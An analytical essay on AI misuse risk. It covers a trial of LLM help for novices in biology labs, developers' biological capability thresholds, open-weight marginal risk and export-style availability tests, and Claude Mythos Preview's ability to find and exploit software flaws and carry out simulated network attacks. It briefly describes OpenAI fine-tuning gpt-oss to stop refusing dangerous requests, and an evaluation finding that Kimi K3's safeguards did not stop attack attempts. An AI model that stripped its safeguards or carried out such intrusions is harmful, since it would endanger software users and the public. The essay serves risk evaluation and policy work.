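*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

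Both groups worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and gave the participants goals but no instructions. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for parts of reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

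| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, but the gap was only one person and could easily be chance. It did better at growing cells, and on average succeeded about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference. Success rates differed significantly between the groups only among people who attended regularly. That result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and because excluding people who stopped attending can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

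AI users also got further through the work, with a higher share of them than of participants without AI completing the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues chose to pool the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

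If a gain of 1.42 per task multiplied over three tasks in a row, the total would be 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial doesn't show that gains build up like this. For the core tasks, the same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### What the trial could detect

A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 participants would have been more than enough to detect that difference. But the work proved much harder than they expected, and with nine successes in total, the trial could detect only a very large effect.

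We can calculate how large. Let p₀ be the success rate with the internet alone and p₁ the rate with AI. For 80% power in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference has to be about

p₁ − p₀ = 2.80 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/76 + p₁(1 − p₁)/77].

With p₀ at 6.6%, p₁ is 22%, more than three times the control rate. For a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, the same approximation lowers the required p₁ to about 20%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, but an exact version that is somewhat stricter, so 22% is the safer figure.

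With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Twelve would have made its success rate 2.4 times as high as the internet group's, but the difference would still not have been significant. The 95% interval around the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI substantially hindering users or more than doubling their success rate. The trial therefore did not show that uplift was negligible.

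Hong and colleagues' result does count against a very large effect, because a trial of that size would detect a fivefold gain, from 5% success without AI to 25% with it, more than nine times in ten. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power, researchers would need about 320 people in each group. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how different trial results would change their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. If a future trial found the same fivefold gain, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

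The same forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. Before they saw the results, their median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Expert estimates used in other risk models, like the cyber models above, could also be wrong. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

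### Skill, materials and stand-in tasks

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and watching. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), started from the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

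Bad advice also played a part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' chat logs and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. They found that only 29 AI users had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The original records had made hand skill look like the main obstacle, because they suggested that 56 AI users had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had then succeeded. But many had requested several options and used the wrong ones, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

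If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly despite poor advice were likely more capable. Still, the SecureBio and RAND researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated. Before this reanalysis appeared, the forecasters' median prediction for AI users in a 2026 repeat was only 7%.

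Other features of the trial also affect how far its results apply to a real attempt today:

| Feature | Likely difference in a real attempt |
|---|---|
| Participants got a working laboratory and materials | Success would be harder |
| Tasks were separate, simplified and harmless | Success would be harder |
| Participants had eight weeks and no human help | A patient or well-connected person might do better |
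| 40% of AI users never uploaded an image | A determined user might get more from a model |
| The models had no safety filters | A model with filters might help less |

Difficulty obtaining materials can reduce a model's absolute uplift while leaving its relative uplift unchanged. Suppose only one novice in 50 could obtain the materials the researchers supplied, and the model didn't help with that. A rise in success from 5% to 25% in the laboratory would become a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% for the whole attempt. The model would still multiply the success rate by five, but the absolute gain would shrink from 20 percentage points to 0.4. Anyone who quotes a laboratory result as a measure of danger needs to say whether they mean absolute or relative uplift.

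Hong and colleagues tested the steps separately, so passing them doesn't show that a participant could have run the whole project alone. Researchers can't safely replace the stand-in tasks with work on a dangerous virus, but they could make the tasks more realistic by asking participants to complete the steps as one continuous project.

### Novices or trained scientists

Novices far outnumber trained biologists, so a model that made novices competent would greatly increase the number of people to worry about. But trained people start much closer to success and can tell when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can check the answers.

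By contrast, several experts who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them cautioned that they could be wrong about this, because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field and may mistake bad help for good.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a more direct comparison, using a beneficial task. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were generalists, and all had access to Claude Mythos 5. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

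Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but six teams are too few to show it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Even if specialists kept a moderate edge, with each specialist team one and a half times as likely as a generalist team to take each place, generalists would still take the top two about one time in eight. Also, no team worked without AI, so the time saved is the graders' guess.

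Success rates are a poor measure of how much AI helps trained people, because many would eventually succeed without it. Time, cost and the number of failed attempts would be better measures. In a commentary published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the 2025 trial argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Until they do, the best laboratory evidence will come from beginners, although some of the most serious concerns are about trained teams.

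### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's policy has separate capability thresholds for two groups of attackers. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For the April 2026 tests, Anthropic used the tools available in 2023 as the baseline.

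In 2026 Anthropic treated its leading models as capable enough to need CB-1 safeguards. It judged that none had reached CB-2, but became less certain of this during the year. In April it cited Mythos Preview's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and in telling good ideas from bad. In June it thought that Mythos 5 might already replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. It reached the same two findings for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

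The CB-1 finding is compatible with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues tested models from 2025, and they couldn't rule out that even those models doubled the success rate. A developer also doesn't have to prove uplift before acting, given how severe the harm could be.

The CB-2 finding is harder to defend because the company needs evidence that a capability is absent. In April it acknowledged that, read literally, "significant help" would cover Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make experts more productive. It chose a stricter reading, under which a model must provide something like continuous access to a world-leading expert. This sensibly keeps CB-2 separate from CB-1, but the company was interpreting its own threshold while deciding whether a model had crossed it.

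Anthropic's trials for CB-2 were also very small. In April, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In June, five teams of three used Mythos 5. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and less on acquiring and producing the agent, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Even if one team in ten could have produced a sound plan with the model's help, there was a 59% chance that all five would fail. Anthropic had other evidence, including experts' detailed accounts of the model's errors, and its finding has to rest mostly on that. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR pointed out how much the decision depended on labour-intensive evaluations.

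### Trials with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest is a trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. Novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

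Money is only part of the reason for the gap. According to METR's commentary, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark. But it occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during that time. The commentary proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This schedule works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a trial finds a worrying degree of uplift, so it suits open-weight models poorly. The developer also needs to have the safeguards ready beforehand, because biological filters probably take months to build.

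## When the capability is already available elsewhere

Even when a model provides a lot of uplift, restricting it may achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In the test p × e × L > C, a free and equally good alternative brings e, the share of the harm that the restriction prevents, close to zero. US export-control officials have a formal procedure for deciding when a product is already available from another source.

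### Foreign availability

American companies need a government licence to export certain goods. If a buyer can get equivalent goods from a foreign company, the licence requirement costs American firms business without keeping anything from the buyer. A trade association can therefore ask the Commerce Department to assess "foreign availability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 768.6 Criteria* lists four conditions, all of which the evidence must meet:

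1. The item is available in fact, because the country makes it or can obtain it from another country.
2. It comes from a source outside the United States.
3. The quantity is large enough to make the control ineffective.
4. The quality is comparable, which includes how long the item lasts and how easy it is to maintain.

A few smuggled machines would fail the third condition, and a crude imitation would fail the fourth. The Bureau of Industry and Security also considers data and recommendations from the Defense and State departments, so it doesn't have to rely on evidence from companies that want to sell the product.

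In July 2014 SEMI, the trade association for chipmaking suppliers, asked for an assessment of plasma etching machines, which cut tiny patterns into silicon. SEMI claimed that Chinese companies already made equivalents. Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* described the assessment as the first in more than 20 years. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) announced that equivalent machines were available abroad.

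The finding alone did not end the control. The etchers were also on a list shared by the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination*, officials sent the State Department a proposal to remove them from that list. A later US rule made the etchers eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. The government could still tighten related controls, and in October 2023 it added more types of chipmaking equipment to two entries on its control list, including the one that had covered the etchers, according to the Federal Register's *Export controls on semiconductor manufacturing items* (2023).

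The requirement for a non-US source is especially useful for AI. A second American supplier doesn't count as an alternative, because the government can control both. If two American developers have equally good models, restricting one would leave attackers with the other, but restricting both would deny them the help. A regulator with authority over both developers therefore shouldn't treat the availability of one model as a reason to leave the other unrestricted. An open-weight model is different because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

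Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so supply is rarely an obstacle. Running a large one takes serious hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. But attackers can rent hardware at low rates. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two older closed models, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

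Quality is harder to judge because an average score can hide a difference that matters. Vals, an AI testing company, had models break into simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 (87%) and the DeepSeek model scored 21 (68%).

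Whether an available model is a good substitute also depends on its reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the better models. Kimi K3 is therefore a good substitute only if the attacker can tolerate failed attempts. Retries may help less with another task in the same evaluation, which was to exploit a known flaw to run the attacker's own code on a target. Kimi K3 did this for none of 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20.

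### Marginal risk and open-weight models

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for open-weight releases. By "marginal risk" they meant the additional risk compared with closed models or existing technology such as search engines. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who poses it.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
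3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth steps cover defenses, which the four export criteria leave out. One example is mail filters that catch phishing messages however well a model writes them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was too weak to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse.

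NTIA's 2024 report, which used "marginal" in the same sense, advised the US government to monitor open-weight models for signs of danger but not to restrict them for now. This was reasonable given the weak evidence about the models of 2024, but we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can train the models to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the released version's refusal rate would have been a poor measure of the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made the larger model as dangerous as they could and tested that version in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

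They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
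|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Web browsing, biology questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors | 264 practice hacking challenges |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with open models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Compared with human experts | Better on some written tests, worse at finding errors in protocols | No human results |

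The open models in the biology comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the release. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cybersecurity. The company's safety advisers concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the model to that threshold. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release.

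They gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so their comparison with open models probably erred on the side of caution by overestimating its lead. On the first question they could have erred in the other direction, since their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and a real attacker might do better.

Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's cybersecurity scores, but a later model suggests that it can achieve more. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which quickly became the leading open model for cyber tasks. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed every improvement to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights and Z.ai's skill and resources could in principle have made similar gains. A worst-case study estimates what attackers can do with current training methods, but the weights will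 still be public when those methods improve.

UK AISI and CAISI later made the same kind of comparison for Kimi K3 and published it four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. They found the model clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. This result was less reassuring on OpenAI's second question than the one for gpt-oss. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot later published the weights.

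### How far open models lag behind

A restriction on a closed model can keep a capability from attackers only until an open model matches it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when no closed model was significantly better. The estimate rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one.

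Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open and closed models, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* also suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In July 2026, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short cybersecurity tasks, and closed models from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Most of the open models it tested in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Another study, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months on cyber tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index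 to assess GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap has widened. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

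The next jump in capability may be harder for open models to match. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Astra was released in September 2026, so if open models stay six to seven months behind, one should match it around March or April 2027.

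### What the delay is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic have limited access to some of their strongest cyber models to give defenders time to find and repair flaws. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 41% would still be vulnerable after four months, the low estimate of the lag, and 21% after seven months, the high estimate. The extra three months would cut the number of exposed systems roughly in half.

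A published security fix can help attackers at first, because it reveals the flaw. In a test described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did so for six releases, and each cost roughly $1,000. Defenders therefore need to both write and finish delivering fixes while the strongest models are still restricted.

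Defenders also need enough people. In October 2026, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cited a report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert thought this looked like "the system working", but expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

Open models help defenders too, so restricting them would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, so the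 balance probably varies by target. A large technology company can use a new model within days, but a small hospital may benefit only once its suppliers adopt it.

### Ten small increases

Comparing each model with the best one already available creates a problem when there are many releases. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and each of ten new models raises the rate by a factor of 1.2 over the one before:

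| Release | Success rate | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Fourth | 4.1% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Seventh | 7.2% | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| Tenth | 12.4% | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

An assessor could reasonably call each 20% increase marginal, meaning too small to matter, but ten of them together multiply the success rate by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If ten different developers release the models, none of them looks reckless, and each release makes the next one easier to justify.

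The baseline for the gpt-oss comparison was three open models released in the previous ten weeks, including Qwen3 Thinking, which was only eleven days old. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical threshold without any single large step. This risk is a good reason for OpenAI to have asked its first question as well as its second.

Small increases are also hard to measure. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. Researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group to detect a 1.2-fold increase from that rate with the usual 80% power, but only about 20 to detect a 6.2-fold increase. A developer that tests each model only against the previous one will almost never find a significant difference, even while the total risk grows several times over.

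### Which baseline to use

One remedy is to fix the date of the baseline, as OpenAI did with 2021 and Anthropic with 2023. The assessor then measures the total increase since that date, so a series of small increases can no longer go undetected. The objection is that a fixed baseline ignores what attackers can already use. If the ninth model in the example is open, withholding the tenth reduces the success rate only from 12.4% to 10.3%.

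This is a sound objection to using only a fixed baseline to decide whether to restrict one model. But the whole rise from 2% to 12.4% is real and still needs a response, which a comparison with the latest model would never prompt. An authority could require safeguards on every closed model above a certain level, or pay for defences outside AI, such as screening orders for dangerous genetic material.

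An authority could also set a cumulative limit, such as allowing AI to at most double an attack's success rate from its level on a reference date. In the example, the first three releases would stay below the limit and the fourth would exceed it. The authority could then act before the risk had grown sixfold, when restricting the next model would still prevent most of the later increase.

The drawback is that the first few developers would use up the allowance, so every developer would have a reason to release early. The limit would also have to cover foreign developers, or their open models would use up the allowance without the authority's consent. That would probably take an international agreement, and the Wassenaar members at least show that governments can maintain a shared control list.

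A baseline that moves with a delay might be easier to introduce. If developers release a new model every two months and compare each one with the best model available a year earlier, the comparison would show a factor of about 3.0 instead of 1.2 by the sixth release. This would detect rapid growth while accounting for attackers already having last year's tools, but it could still miss slow growth over many years.

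Whatever the baseline, assessors should treat open and closed models differently when they calculate what attackers can already use. An open model adds to the risk permanently, and later improvements in training may increase that risk, while a closed model's contribution is partly reversible. A proposed open release therefore needs a larger safety margin than a closed one with the same test scores.

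## Claude Mythos Preview and release to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. The model was closed, so Anthropic could choose who used it. It gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software, and did not plan a general release.

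According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

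Anthropic hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less risky Opus model, and to let security professionals apply for verification if the safeguards interfered with their work. It gave no date and no figure for how much misuse the safeguards had to stop, so outsiders couldn't tell when Anthropic would consider them good enough.

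### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker who finds a software flaw still has to exploit it, for example by turning it into a working way to crash or take control of a machine. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in both finding and exploiting flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an attack that gave complete control of a server, with no human help after the first request.

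The age of a flaw says little about its danger. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. Their comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on the market, is more useful:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in a repeat of the experiment |
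| Targets fully taken over, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this skill at developing attacks was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic had not trained the model for it. It came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers who make similar improvements will probably get it too.

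Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld their details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so it can later prove that it had them at the time. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the result is good evidence that those reports were mostly real, but the figure may not hold for the rest.

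### What attackers would no longer need

Claude Mythos Preview replaced a good deal of expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. These engineers were presumably good programmers, so they resemble the "technical non-expert" in the safety-case template more than a complete novice.

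It also saved time and money. Expert testers said that some attacks the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer measure of cost because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

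Attackers can also use flaws that developers have already published and fixed, because many systems haven't installed the update. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One of the harder attacks took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

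### What still stood in the way

In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them. Its successful attacks on Linux required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines the damage a malicious web page can do. This omission makes the figure of 181 less informative, but it isn't evidence that the model can't get past a browser sandbox, since it did so in other work.

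Carlini and colleagues expect the model to weaken defences that work only by making an attack tedious, because it can complete tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain important. In the aircraft example, the one-way data link is more like a hard barrier, and the software filter is more like a defence that only adds tedium.

AISI tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

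Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the difference between the versions could be chance. A second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The first version got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, but the newer one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

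The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- The network was small, and the attacker already had a way in.
- Nobody was defending it, and it lacked the defensive software that companies often install.
- The model lost nothing by setting off alarms.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test had no alarms, which could greatly reduce the success rate. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of attacks would go unnoticed to the end, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. But the model was still improving when it reached the test's computing limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

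### Mythos Preview against other models

About a month after Mythos Preview's launch, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many cybersecurity tests and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that part of the confusion arose because Mythos Preview had two versions. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, but Project Glasswing's members had received a stronger one. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that they barely showed which was better. The near tie cited in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* may have the same explanation.

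Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to develop attacks. It estimated that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This is a large jump in developing attacks, but Epoch AI was much less sure about the ability to find flaws. Organisations that used Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but they were also spending far more on looking for them.

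IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* disagrees, calling the discovery of previously unknown flaws the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI's view seems better supported, because a count of discoveries can't show what an older model would have found with the same budget.

Results from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, also suggest a smaller advance in discovery. Its lead developer reported in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had flagged five supposed security flaws. His team confirmed one, of low severity; three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the AI tools curl had already used. But even a much better tool would find little if few flaws were left, so the result is better evidence of the earlier tools' value than of this one's limits.

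### What cheaper models could reproduce

The strongest challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed cheaper models the code containing some of the published flaws. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which was harder.

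Fort had given the models the function that contained the flaw, often with hints about what to look for. He acknowledged that a real search starts with a whole codebase and no hints, so his results were an upper bound on what the models could do unaided. A critic, Chase Brower, then found that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the code had been fixed. When Fort repeated the test several times, only one model recognised the fixed code as safe every time.

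False alarms matter much more in a full search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed. A model that flags all five flawed functions and half of the sound ones gives its user about 5,000 reports to check. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the sound functions, the user has about 105 to check.

Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered the objection with a simple program that has a cheap model examine every file and then check its own findings. Each of six models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least one of three runs when given the whole 1,653-line file that contained it. Fort then scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. The program left hundreds of candidates, and his team used coding assistants to review the best 30 to 40. Some were previously unknown bugs, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Running the models cost less than $100 for the whole project, not counting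 the team's time.

Others got similar results:

- The blogger clearbluejar ran the program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. They seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, then found it on another run among 30 false alarms. An extra check cut the false alarms to five.
- In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reported reproducing published findings and discovering new flaws with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open GLM 5.1, using a specialised workflow.
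- The security company behind Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* also reproduced some of the work, but noted that outsiders could inspect only the examples with published fixes.

The new flaws are better evidence than the reproduced ones, because people who reproduce a known flaw know roughly where it is and can keep adjusting their method until the model finds it. Together, these results show fairly convincingly that cheaper models can find serious flaws when a well-designed system directs them and someone checks the output. They don't show that a cheap model could have made all of Anthropic's discoveries.

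They show even less about exploiting the flaws. Fort asked the models to reason about an attack on FreeBSD, and several gave plausible answers, but he didn't have them build one. He accepts that building exploits may depend more on the leading models, and AISLE later claimed to match Mythos only at finding and fixing flaws. Carlini and colleagues mention that another company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. For an expert who could provide that guidance, Mythos Preview's uplift on this attack was mostly time saved, but it may have made the attack possible for someone who couldn't.

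The replication dispute therefore weakens the claim that defenders needed Mythos Preview to find flaws more than it weakens the case for keeping the model from attackers.

### Severity and usefulness to defenders

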